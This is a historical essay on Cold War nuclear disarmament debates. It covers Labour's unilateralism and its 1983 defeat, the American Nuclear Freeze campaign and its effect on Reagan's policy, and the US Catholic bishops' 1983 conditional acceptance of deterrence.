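Michael Foot, one of CND's founders, became Labour's leader in November 1980, and this time the leader and the conference agreed on unilateralism. According to *British defence policy* (1987), the 1982 conference passed the milder of two disarmament resolutions by 4,927,000 votes to 1,195,000, well over the two-thirds majority needed to put a policy into the party's programme. The delegates rejected leaving NATO by more than three to one each year from 1980 to 1982. Labour's voters were much less keen on disarmament than its delegates. In a 1980 Gallup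 poll, 26 per cent of them thought giving up nuclear weapons was a good idea and 61 per cent a bad one.

The manifesto for the election of June 1983, included in the Labour Party's *Labour manifestos*, dealt separately with the three weapons:

- **Cruise missiles.** Labour would refuse to accept them and remove any that had already arrived.
- **Trident.** Labour would cancel it.
- **Polaris.** Labour would propose including it "in the nuclear disarmament negotiations in which Britain must take part".

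Labour also promised to carry through a "non-nuclear defence policy" during the next parliament, which meant removing all nuclear weapons and bases from British soil and waters. Britain would stay in NATO and try to persuade the alliance to adopt a non-nuclear strategy. The party argued that "unilateralism and multilateralism must go hand in hand".

Labour's policy was clear on cruise and Trident but not on Polaris. The party could keep both of its promises only if the talks succeeded before the next election. If Moscow offered nothing, a Labour government would have to decide whether to scrap the submarines anyway. A campaign briefing from the Conservative Research Department's *The Vital Issue* (1983) asked why the Russians should negotiate seriously if Britain had already said it would disarm regardless.

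Labour's leaders gave different answers. Denis Healey, the deputy leader and a former defence secretary, said that Britain would not get rid of Polaris "unless the Russians cut their forces aimed at us". Foot told a Birmingham audience on 24 May that a vote for Labour was a vote for a Britain without nuclear weapons. The Communist daily, the Morning Star, demanded that Foot repeat the unconditional pledge, and the Conservatives reprinted its complaint.

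James Callaghan, prime minister until 1979, then rejected the policy outright, saying in Cardiff on 25 May that Britain should not dismantle Polaris without getting anything in return. In March he and another former prime minister, Harold Wilson, had joined more than 20 Labour MPs in a group opposed to unilateralism, as NZPA's *Former P.M.s lead revolt* reported.

The Conservatives' question about bargaining was a good one, but it also applied to them. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had offered to cut the SS-20s facing Europe to 162, the number of missiles he counted in the British and French forces. Moscow was therefore prepared to include Polaris in a deal. Thatcher's government refused to put it into the talks, arguing that such a small force was the minimum Britain needed. Healey was nearly alone in proposing to bargain with Polaris, and his party's manifesto had undercut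 him.

### How much of the defeat was due to defence

The Conservatives won 397 of the 650 seats on 9 June, Labour 209, and the Alliance of the Liberals and the new Social Democratic Party (SDP) 23. In Great Britain the Conservatives took 44 per cent of the vote, Labour 28 and the Alliance 26. Labour came within 700,000 votes of finishing third (Cowling 2017, *1983 and All That*).

*British defence policy* makes a strong case that nuclear weapons mattered in the 1983 election, and suggests that defence might even have decided it. In one poll, defence came second to unemployment among the issues that influenced voters, whereas in 1979 only 2 per cent had said it affected their vote. The Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep nuclear arms. Of the people who had thought of deserting Labour, 42 per cent gave defence as their main reason.

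The last suggestion is overstated. The Conservatives already led Labour by 47 per cent to 34 in the first ten polls of the campaign, by Cowling's averages. They finished 16 points ahead, so most of the lead existed before Healey and Foot began contradicting each other. The unilateralist policy was well known by then and may have contributed to Labour's early deficit, but the polls cannot show how much.

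Labour fell in the polls during the row over Polaris. The pollster Harris put the party at 36 per cent on 19 and 20 May and at 30 a week later, and Gallup had it dropping from 33 to 28 at about the same time. The samples were around a thousand, so some of this could be chance. The Conservatives gained nothing from Labour's fall over the whole campaign, while the Alliance rose by seven points, about as much as Labour lost. Like Labour, the Alliance proposed to cancel Trident, but it would have kept Polaris for the time being.

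The SDP's founders left Labour in 1981 partly over defence, but also over Europe and the party's constitution. Two of them, David Owen and William Rodgers, had published pamphlets against Labour's line on nuclear weapons in 1980. If the split contributed to Labour's defeat, then unilateralism indirectly did too. New constituency boundaries, which were unrelated to the defence dispute, cost Labour an estimated nine seats and gave the Conservatives 21.

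Political scientists disagree about how much the Falklands war, in which Britain recaptured the islands from Argentina in June 1982, raised Conservative support. Sanders and colleagues (1987), in *Government Popularity and the Falklands War*, calculated that it added at most three points for three months, and attributed most of the party's recovery to voters' growing optimism about their own finances. Clarke, Mishler and Whiteley, in *Recapturing The Falklands*, replied that the earlier paper's statistical method misleads when the possible causes rise and fall together, and found a strong effect using a different method. Healey made matters worse for Labour on 1 June 1983 by accusing Thatcher of "glorying in slaughter". The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of MT's private files for 1983* credits the quarrel with pushing Labour below 30 per cent, but MORI and Gallup had both put the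 party below that level before he spoke.

Foot's leadership probably did at least as much damage. According to Ipsos' *The 'Falklands Factor' Revisited*, MORI concluded that the leaders' images mattered more in 1983 than issues or the parties' images, and that voters saw Thatcher more favourably than Foot. The Observer described his campaign as unprepared and his speeches as rambling. His audiences grew enthusiastic only when he ended his speeches with world peace and unilateral disarmament, but they were mostly party loyalists.

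The Conservatives' private polling may explain the result better than any of this. In May, Britto (1983) told the party that Labour was "particularly vulnerable" on defence. In early June, with about three million people out of work, a further note by Britto (1983) put the two parties level on unemployment. Since Labour could not lead on unemployment even then, it was likely to lose whatever its defence policy. CND is right to call it a myth that Foot's defence policy lost the election, though the policy very likely made the defeat worse.

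### Cruise missiles and the British bomb

At the party conference that autumn, the veteran campaigner Fenner Brockway argued that more people had voted to end Trident and cruise than had voted for Thatcher. His arithmetic was right for Trident, since Labour and the Alliance together won 54 per cent of the vote, but not for cruise, because the Alliance had left open whether it would accept the missiles. He also assumed that people had voted for every policy of the party they chose.

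MORI asked about the weapons directly. The table combines its results from Ipsos' *Nuclear weapons and disarmament* and *Cruise missiles*, using polls that covered both subjects.

| Date of poll | Britain should get rid of nuclear weapons even if others keep theirs | Britain should allow cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | 23% yes, 69% no | 31% yes, 59% no (asked about American nuclear weapons in general) |
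| January 1983 | 23% yes, 72% no | 36% yes, 54% no |
| 6 May 1983 | 19% yes, 72% no | 44% yes, 42% no |
| 28 October 1983 | 25% yes, 73% no | 43% yes, 51% no |

Opinion on cruise missiles changed considerably, and at the start of 1983 a majority agreed with CND. Support for unilateral nuclear disarmament never rose above a quarter in these polls, although another MORI poll, in March 1983, found 32 per cent support. The wording varied, and some versions of the first question covered American weapons in Britain as well as British ones.

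Many opponents of cruise missiles seem to have worried about who controlled them. A British newspaper poll, reported in November 1983 and archived by Papers Past, found 47 per cent against the missiles and 37 per cent for them, reversing the balance of opinion at the election. It also found that 68 per cent thought America would fire them from Britain against the British government's wishes. Someone who held that view could want Britain to keep its own bomb because Britain controlled it.

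Trident was also unpopular. In the House of Lords, a peer cited a poll in which 63 per cent disapproved of buying it and 53 per cent wanted to scrap Polaris as well (Hansard, 1982). The minister replied that the result depended entirely on how the pollster worded the question. Two Gallup polls support his point about wording. In one, commissioned by a group opposed to CND, 68 per cent said Britain should keep its bomb as long as the Russians had theirs (Laurence, 1985). In the other, which CND had commissioned a month earlier with different wording, more people opposed a nuclear arsenal than supported one.

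Taken together, the polls suggest that Labour could have opposed cruise and Trident without losing many votes if it had kept Polaris until it could trade it for concessions. That was roughly Healey's position, but to unilateralists it abandoned the principle that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons without requiring anything in return.

### Labour gives up unilateralism

Neil Kinnock, who succeeded Foot in October 1983, was also a unilateralist, and he tried to make the policy coherent. In December 1986 he promised to scrap Polaris, cancel Trident, close the American nuclear bases and spend the money on conventional forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Non-Nuclear Policy Won't Hurt NATO, British Laborites Assert* quoted him calling this a choice between "nuclear pretense and real defense". Healey had written that NATO would still need American nuclear weapons at sea to deter a Soviet nuclear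 attack. Labour would have given up the British bomb and the American nuclear bases while still relying on American deterrence, which is hard to reconcile with a moral refusal of nuclear threats.

Labour lost again in 1987, although its share of the vote rose by about three points with a plainer version of the policy that had been blamed for its 1983 defeat. The party's 1988 conference kept unilateralism, but CND admitted in a briefing for trade unionists that the vote was close and warned that some in the party were trying to tone the policy down. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty to remove the cruise missiles, so the unilateralists were losing the most popular part of their case and negotiation had begun to look productive. In May 1989 Labour's ruling committee adopted multilateral disarmament instead. According to Learning on Screen's *Neil Kinnock on nuclear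 weapons and defence policy* (1989), Kinnock told the Welsh party conference that this was not a sell-out of principle, but did not fully answer whether he would ever use nuclear weapons. The full conference approved the change that autumn.

Gerald Kaufman, who had called Labour's 1983 manifesto "the longest suicide note in history", later pledged as the party's foreign affairs spokesman to keep Trident until an international agreement eliminated all nuclear weapons (Julian Lewis, *Labour retreats from unilateralism*). Abolition was still Labour's goal, but Britain would now be among the last countries to disarm. Scott (2006) observes in *Labour and the Bomb* that the party argued fiercely about nuclear weapons in opposition but kept them whenever it governed.

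In July 2026 Labour's Andy Burnham announced billions of pounds for the next generation of the deterrent, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Nuclear Weapons (UK)*, which put the investment in new Dreadnought-class submarines at £8.4 billion. Britain is also adding an airborne nuclear system, which Morning Star's *The hidden expansion of Britain's nuclear strategy* criticises. On 26 November the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, announced a further £8 billion for submarine maintenance. nuclear-news' *Labour pledge to divert money from services to fund nuclear weapons* (2026) quotes him as saying "we will prioritise our nuclear deterrent", even if the money had to come from other departments.

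## The Nuclear Freeze campaign, 1980 to 1984

While British campaigners argued over whether their country should disarm alone, Americans built a larger movement around a more modest demand. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had done so. Neither would have to scrap existing weapons at first. Randall Forsberg proposed the freeze. She had spent years as a researcher in Stockholm counting the superpowers' nuclear weapons before she began a doctorate at MIT.

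### One demand for a divided movement

In 1979, American peace groups were small and had different goals, from cancelling a single missile to total disarmament. That summer the Senate began to consider SALT II, a treaty with Moscow that capped long-range missiles and bombers but let both sides build the next generation. President Carter withdrew it in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Campaigners had been unsure whether to defend it. Randy Kehler, who became the freeze campaign's coordinator, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987) that the treaty achieved so little that it might fool people into thinking there had been more progress than there was.

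In December 1979 Forsberg spoke to about 600 activists. According to her account in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, she told them they could create a national movement if they united behind one demand that went beyond stopping a single weapon but fell short of complete disarmament. It had to bind the Soviets too, because unilateralism put Americans off. Several of the groups were already calling for an American moratorium, so she was asking them to extend it to the Soviet Union. She had earlier wanted to include an end to military intervention abroad, but dropped the idea. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

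Her new institute and three religious peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. The Heritage Foundation's hostile critique, *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, quotes the call's central demand for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons.

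The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes the details that Forsberg added later. Both countries would stop producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, assembling additional warheads and testing new missiles. They could repair old weapons or replace them with others of the same type. Thermonuclear warheads need upkeep because they contain tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. Without new production, the stock would fall to a quarter in 24 years, so a strict halt that included tritium would have slowly disarmed both sides. Forsberg's supporters were willing to let reactors make enough tritium to prevent that, and to leave disarmament to later negotiations.

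Abolitionists could support a freeze because it would end the arms race and open the way to deep cuts. People who cared mainly about stability could support it because it would stop three weapons the United States was about to deploy: the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads; the submarine-launched Trident II; and the Pershing II in Europe. All were accurate enough for counterforce attacks. Forsberg argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* (1982), an article for Scientific American, that a freeze would preserve the existing balance and reduce the danger of a launch in response to a false alarm.

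Even the gradual loss of confidence in untested missiles could help. Suppose again that each side has 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and that each missile works 80 per cent of the time. A first strike leaves the victim with 20 missiles, of which 16 work. If years without testing lower both sides' success rate to 60 per cent, the same strike leaves 40 missiles, of which 24 work. Retaliation becomes stronger, up to a point, because the attacker needs nearly all its missiles to work and the victim needs only some.

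### A plan measured in decades

Forsberg was an abolitionist. In a later interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, she called deterrence a threat to commit genocide. But she expected eliminating nuclear weapons to take at least 25 years and perhaps more than 50, and compared her generation to people who had opposed slavery a century before it ended.

Forsberg expected such a long wait because she believed that governments kept huge arsenals mainly to deter another conventional world war. In *Freeze and beyond* (1984), she argued that they would not cut to a few hundred weapons until they had brought conventional war largely under control, and could not hope to reach zero while it remained possible. Fear of nuclear war had not restrained the superpowers when they fought in Vietnam and Afghanistan. She told WGBH she was afraid that nobody could yet count on them to keep the peace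 without nuclear weapons.

Forsberg therefore shared the arms controllers' worry about the last stages of disarmament, but thought campaigners could change the conditions that caused it. In her plan, the superpowers would withdraw their troops from the Third World after the freeze, and countries would gradually limit their armed forces to defence. In their introduction to *Toward a Theory of Peace*, her posthumously published dissertation, Matthew Evangelista and Neta Crawford quote her explanation for starting so modestly. She thought people despaired of reaching a disarmed peace, so the movement needed "a set of powerfully attractive intermediate goals".

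### From town meetings to Central Park

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 in which the campaign would win over peace groups first, then the main interest groups and the wider public, and only then enter electoral politics. Local supporters moved faster. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that a freeze proposal was on the ballot in 62 towns in western Massachusetts in November 1980, and that 59 approved it. Most towns in the area also voted for Ronald Reagan that day, although he had promised a military build-up.

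The campaign set up its headquarters in St. Louis, away from the east coast peace groups. Kehler remembered a first-year budget of about $40,000. The organiser Arnie Alpert said that 15 or 18 Vermont towns voted for the freeze in 1981 (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arnie Alpert, 1987*). In March 1982, 159 of 180 towns voted for it.

Officials in the new Reagan administration had helped the campaign by talking about surviving and even winning a nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) gave the administration "ironic credit" for creating the conditions for a revolt. In an April 1982 poll, 74 per cent of Americans favoured a verifiable freeze by both countries and 18 per cent opposed it.

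On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people gathered in New York's Central Park, the largest political demonstration in the United States up to then. By Wittner's count, freeze proposals were on the ballot that autumn in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, and about a third of the electorate could vote on them. The campaign won in nine of the states and lost in only three of the localities. Other accounts give slightly different totals.

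Reagan told a press conference in November that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated it.

### What Congress did to the freeze

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, and two congressmen introduced the same text in the House. The campaign had meant to stay out of Washington until its local base was stronger. Kehler recalled that he and Forsberg discussed the plan with Kennedy by telephone and were torn, but let it go ahead. According to *Toward a Theory of Peace*, Forsberg thought it was a mistake to make the freeze a partisan issue so early.

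The wording grew more cautious as the politicians took it up:

| Text | What the two governments, or the next president, should do |
|---|---|
| Forsberg's "Call", April 1980 | "adopt a mutual freeze" |
| Kennedy-Hatfield resolution, March 1982 | "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, then negotiate reductions |
| House resolution, May 1983 | Pursue "the objective of negotiating" a freeze, then of negotiating reductions |
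| Democratic platform, 1984 | Start temporary moratoria on certain tests and deployments, leading to talks on a full freeze |

In August 1982 the House rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202. After heavy White House lobbying, it adopted an alternative that called for reductions to equal levels before a freeze. Freeze supporters then claimed to have added 20 to 30 seats in the November elections. That seems too high, because the Democrats gained only 26 seats in total, and unemployment in a severe recession would also have helped them. In December Congress held up money for the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, though Congress had only delayed the missile.

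The House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Its opponents had already attached amendments that called for a vigorous programme of nuclear research and better protection of American forces, and one that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period. Both sides claimed victory. Kehler thought the freeze had survived the amendments basically intact. He was much angrier when, within weeks, the same House voted for the MX missile. Activists began to use the name "Freeze Phony" for members who had supported both. The resolution was not binding, so the two votes did not formally conflict. Kehler guessed that fewer than a hundred of the members who voted for it, and perhaps only 50, had ever thought a freeze was a good idea.

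The Republican-controlled Senate set the freeze proposal aside on 31 October 1983, by 58 votes to 40. Several senators promoted a rival proposal called the build-down, under which the United States would retire two old warheads for each new one it deployed. At its December conference, the campaign tried to recover from the defeat by asking Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests and deployments as long as the Soviets halted theirs. Under this plan, members of Congress could no longer support the freeze and still vote for the MX missile, and the number of supporters in Congress fell.

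Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. Forsberg blamed Democratic leaders for taking the advice of arms control experts who opposed a freeze and wanted to keep modernising nuclear weapons. As a result, she said, the candidates did not differ deeply enough for the freeze to become an issue.

### The arms controllers' case against a halt

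Experts who had supported SALT II split over the freeze. Some endorsed it mainly to push Reagan into negotiating. Others thought it would preserve the weapons that made the balance dangerous and prevent governments from building safer ones. A freeze would have stopped Midgetman, a proposed missile that would be hard to find because it was mobile and would give an enemy little reason to attack it because it carried only one warhead. It would also have stopped the Trident II, whose longer range would give submarines more ocean to hide in. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) added that armies were replacing large, inaccurate warheads with smaller, more precise ones, and that a freeze would stop this.

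Forsberg's allies answered that submarines already gave both sides a secure second-strike force, and that one new weapon was rarely added without others. The build-down supports the second argument. According to *Toward a Theory of Peace*, the build-down's sponsors wanted Midgetman, and the administration was happy to accept it as long as it could also have the MX. The United States later deployed 50 MX missiles and cancelled Midgetman.

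The Reagan administration objected on different grounds, arguing that the Soviet Union was ahead, especially in large land-based missiles that could destroy American silos, and that a freeze would make that lead permanent. In Europe, about 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles had no American equivalent. Supporters replied that the United States had more strategic warheads, most of them on submarines and bombers, and that each side had far more than it needed to destroy the other. The physicists Feiveson and von Hippel noted that when Reagan rejected the freeze for codifying "existing Soviet advantages", he was referring to counterforce weapons. Reagan and Forsberg agreed about which weapons a freeze would stop, but Reagan wanted to build them.

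A more awkward objection was that Forsberg's freeze did not cover anti-aircraft missiles or submarine detection, so old American bombers would face steadily better Soviet defences. Her supporters expected jamming to keep the bombers effective, and relied on the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences to ensure that ballistic missiles could get through. The House added air defences to its version in 1983, but this gave negotiators more to define and inspectors more to check.

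Supporters argued that a total ban was easier to verify than a ceiling, because a single new missile would prove a violation, while inspectors enforcing a limit of 200 missiles a year would have to count them. Critics replied that nobody could reliably detect the assembly of warheads or tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without inspections that both governments would refuse. Many of these critics had defended SALT II's verification provisions.

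The critics were probably right that some cheating would go undetected, but it would hardly have mattered when each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. Building 200 more in secret would have added 1 per cent at most. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that the explosive power of 400 one-megaton bombs could devastate either country, and that extra weapons added little to what each side already had. Schelling had used the same argument to support high ceilings on weapons. But the case for trusting a freeze would weaken as the reductions Forsberg wanted took place, because hidden warheads would matter more in smaller arsenals.

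The claim that a freeze could be negotiated quickly is harder to defend. Critics expected years of talks over definitions while both sides kept building weapons. Supporters pointed out that earlier negotiators had already settled many of the terms, and that the Soviet Union had endorsed the idea. It proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations in October 1983, and the General Assembly adopted the proposal by 84 votes to 19. But the proposal came weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and the United States never tested whether the Soviet Union would accept the inspections.

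### The complaint from the left

Some radicals thought the freeze was co-optation, because it left tens of thousands of warheads in place and made American action depend on Soviet agreement. Many activists in European Nuclear Disarmament, which E. P. Thompson had helped to found, saw it as an obstacle to removing nuclear weapons from western Europe, unilaterally if necessary. Forsberg replied that she had never meant the freeze to be permanent. She also thought each step had to be worth taking for its own sake, because a movement that expected to need decades could not sustain itself on its final goal alone.

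That answered the objection to her proposal, but not to what politicians turned it into. Kehler came to agree with the radicals in part. He believed the campaign went wrong when it broke the freeze into "bite-sized pieces" that Congress might accept. He said lobbyists had to work with the votes available, but if a citizens' movement did the same, nobody would be asking for the larger change.

### Whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy

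Wittner makes the strongest case that the freeze campaign influenced the Reagan administration. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told him that officials had feared for the weapons budget and the 1984 election, and had organised "a huge effort" across several departments to discredit the freeze. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many in the administration saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. In April 1982, soon after the resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

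This evidence shows that officials took the movement seriously and that Reagan changed his language. The remark to Shultz is stronger evidence of the movement's influence because it links a proposal to public pressure, but Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons for reasons of his own. *Toward a Theory of Peace* says more cautiously that the movement "probably reinforced" this dislike.

Some of the larger claims about the freeze campaign's influence are hard to reconcile with the dates. A Wilson Center summary of a talk by Wittner credits growing public opposition with Reagan's "zero option", the proposal to eliminate all American and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Reagan announced it in November 1981, when few people in Washington had heard of the freeze. Kehler recalled that when he and Forsberg visited the State Department early in 1982, an official admitted that the European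 demonstrations were "a little frightening" but had no idea what the freeze was. The History News Network quotes Reagan's recollection that feeling in West Germany and other European countries had pushed his first secretary of state toward talks. The zero option is therefore better evidence of the European movements' influence than of the freeze campaign's.

The political scientist David Meyer was less flattering in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), arguing that the government absorbed the protest by making limited concessions. The House voted for a non-binding resolution, and Reagan softened his tone and returned to negotiations, while most of the weapons programmes continued. Forsberg herself told WGBH that Americans become frightened when their government stops talking to Moscow and calm down once talks resume, whatever the talks produce. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense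 Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield, which Forsberg believed was his answer to the freeze. Kehler thought SDI was laughable until he saw a promotional film at the 1984 Republican convention that denounced the arms race and deterrence in the freeze's own terms. If Forsberg was right about SDI, the campaign had more influence than Meyer allowed, but some of that influence helped produce a programme that threatened the ABM Treaty, on which her freeze relied.

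Those who credit the arms build-up reject both accounts. ZNetwork quotes George Bush as saying that the Russians could not keep up, and that "all those nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War. In *Struggling with The Bomb*, Ford (2025), a former State Department official, argues that Wittner's own evidence does not support his conclusions. Ford holds that American leaders won more from Moscow when they resisted protesters and built weapons to bargain with. He also points out that protest puts pressure on elected governments but hardly any on dictatorships. Thompson's campaign in Europe had the same weakness, and the Freeze still had it despite making its demand of both superpowers.

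NATO began to deploy its new missiles in late 1983, and in 1987 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that removed them along with its own. The order of events fits Ford's argument. But the Soviet Union first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and the important concessions came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Gorbachev told an American newspaper that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Wittner accepts this, but Gorbachev had good reason at the time to please the newspaper's readers.

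Soviet records of what Gorbachev and his colleagues said in private would be better evidence. If the build-up was decisive, the records should show them discussing the MX, SDI or the cost of matching either when they decided to make concessions. If Wittner is right about Gorbachev, the records should show that they made concessions because they expected Western publics to respond to Soviet restraint. For Reagan, the useful documents are those in which officials chose a negotiating position, since speeches could change for electoral reasons alone. Meyer's account would gain support if the administration timed its offers to coincide with close votes on weapons such as the MX and lost interest once it had the money. But Reagan kept pursuing reductions after the movement had faded, and well after his re-election had removed the electoral threat that McFarlane feared, which counts against Meyer's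 account.

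## The Catholic bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence

On 3 May 1983, the day before the House of Representatives passed its freeze resolution, America's Catholic bishops voted 238 to 9 to adopt a pastoral letter on nuclear war. In *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), they accepted nuclear deterrence on several conditions, including that it serve as a step toward disarmament. Falk makes much the same demand of arms control. The later history of the bishops' conditions is therefore some evidence on whether people can accept nuclear weapons temporarily without helping to make them permanent.

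### The problem of conditional threats

Catholic teaching begins with a presumption against war and permits it only if it meets the just-war criteria, two of which matter most for nuclear weapons. Discrimination forbids any deliberate attack on civilians, whatever good might come of it. Proportion forbids an attack whose likely harm, including unintended harm to civilians, outweighs what it achieves. Bombing a city to kill its inhabitants fails the test of discrimination, while bombing an army headquarters in the same city could pass that test and still fail the test of proportion.

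Deterrence is harder to judge because, if it works, no one fires a weapon. The theologian Richard McCormick, in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Problem of Intention*, starts from the traditional view that it is wrong to intend, or seriously threaten, what it would be wrong to do. A man who says he will commit adultery if the weather is too bad for tennis is already an adulterer in moral terms, even if the weather turns out fine. Germain Grisez, another theologian, argued that it is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people, even reluctantly and conditionally, and that American deterrence was wrong because it involved that intention.

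Other Catholic writers tried to avoid this conclusion. John Connery, a Jesuit, argued that merely possessing the weapons deters an enemy and requires no express intention to use them. His fellow Jesuit John Langan replied that a settled intention never to use them would make them useless. A president who was bluffing might privately resolve never to retaliate, but the crews in the silos and submarines must be ready to fire, so the bluff depends on many other people having the forbidden intention.

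David Hollenbach thought no use of nuclear weapons could be justified, but he distinguished the intention to use them from the intention to prevent war. He would tolerate a deterrence policy if it made war less likely and arms reductions more likely. McCormick doubted that this solved the problem, because a government that seriously threatens to use nuclear weapons to prevent war seems to intend their use as a means. Michael Novak argued that the intention lies in the weapons system, which has "readiness for use" built into it, rather than in the people who run it. McCormick asked what sense it made to maintain such a system if those people were not ready to use it.

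Langan's own solution was that some nuclear attacks, such as one on a warship far out at sea, might pass both tests. If so, a government could keep weapons for those uses without intending anything immoral. McCormick agreed that such cases were conceivable but doubted that they could justify keeping an arsenal unrelated to them.

Grisez's argument is the most consistent of these, but it requires a state to give up its deterrent whatever its enemies do. Joseph O'Hare, the editor of the Catholic magazine America, considered that irresponsible and called the existing deterrent the "least dangerous" choice. McCormick pointed out that O'Hare was comparing the danger of suffering something terrible with the danger of doing it, and traditional Catholic morality does not treat those as equivalent.

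### The Pope's formula and the three drafts

In 1976 the American bishops condemned both attacks on civilians and threats of such attacks. Three years later Cardinal John Krol told a Senate committee that the Church could tolerate possession of nuclear weapons as long as there was hope of negotiating them away. If that hope disappeared, he said, the Church would "almost certainly" have to condemn possession as well as use. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* later criticized the second draft of the pastoral letter for dropping his "almost".

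A committee under Archbishop Joseph Bernardin began work in November 1980 and circulated its first draft in June 1982. That month Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, read a papal message to a United Nations session on disarmament. John Paul II (1982) wrote in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" in current conditions, "not as an end in itself but as a step on the way" to progressive disarmament. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, which always carried a real danger of explosion.

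The bishops took their guidance on deterrence from this message, as Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reported, and quoted it in the final letter. The message made the American bishops much less likely to condemn deterrence outright. But the Pope had not explained how to tell whether deterrence was serving as a step toward disarmament, and the bishops tried to work that out.

The bishops' first draft described a "marginally justifiable" deterrent, and the White House objected. In July 1982 National Security Council staff drafted a letter of complaint for William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, to sign. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library lists the folder containing it as *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, where "active measures" means Soviet influence operations. The staff complained that the bishops had ignored Reagan's arms control proposals and had wrongly supposed that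 the United States targeted civilians. They also opposed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They argued that the danger of escalation begins as soon as major powers fight at all, and that such a pledge might tempt the Soviet Union to invade western Europe with conventional forces.

In January 1983 Clark assured Bernardin that the United States targeted the Soviet armed forces and the industry that could sustain a war, not "the Soviet civilian population as such". The bishops accepted that this met the test of discrimination, at least in principle. They were not satisfied that the attacks would be proportionate, because the American war plan reportedly included 60 military targets in Moscow alone. If a strike on each killed an average of 20,000 civilians, more than a million people would die even though none of them were targets. Officials admitted to the bishops that in a large exchange,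 the deaths from attacks on military targets would be almost indistinguishable from those caused by attacking cities directly.

Bernardin and his colleagues also met European bishops at the Vatican on 18 and 19 January. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter* quoted Bernardin as saying that they agreed on the Church's basic teaching and that any differences were over how to apply it. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms* reported that the Pope asked the Americans to keep the teaching separate from its application. The final letter therefore distinguished binding principles, such as the immunity of civilians, from the bishops' own policy judgments, such as no first use, with which Catholics could disagree. This weakened the letter on the point that mattered most to Washington, because the administration said that it already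 accepted the binding principle and mainly disagreed with a policy judgment that the bishops now presented as open to debate.

Reagan's officials also won explicit recognition of their interest in arms control. The third draft, in April, changed the call for a "halt" to new nuclear weapons to a "curb", but the full assembly restored "halt" in May. The bishops' wording closely resembled the freeze proposal, though they said in a note that they had chosen their own words so that nobody could identify them with one political initiative. The largest change was probably the omission, which McCormick observed, of the earlier drafts' discussion of whether a deterrent threat implies a wrongful intention.

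### What the bishops accepted and on what terms

The bishops ruled out any attack on cities or other mainly civilian targets, even after an enemy had destroyed American cities. They added that no Christian could rightfully carry out orders deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants.

The bishops saw no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war "on however restricted a scale". But they recognised that NATO relied on the threat of first use to deter a Soviet invasion, so they urged the alliance to move rapidly toward no first use while it built up other defences.

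The bishops were less definite about limited nuclear war. They asked, among other things, whether leaders would know what was happening, whether commanders could still choose their targets carefully amid the destruction, and whether casualties would still run into the millions. They put the burden of proof on those who thought a nuclear war could stay limited, but they did not prohibit every possible nuclear retaliation against a military target.

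This left room for a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" of deterrence. No deterrence strategy could include an intention to kill innocent people. The bishops then set out three criteria:

1. Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Planning for prolonged nuclear strikes and counterstrikes, or for "prevailing" in a nuclear war, is unacceptable.
2. "Sufficiency" to deter is adequate, and a government must reject the quest for superiority.
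3. Deterrence should be "a step on the way toward progressive disarmament". Everyone must assess each proposed new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it makes such steps more or less likely.

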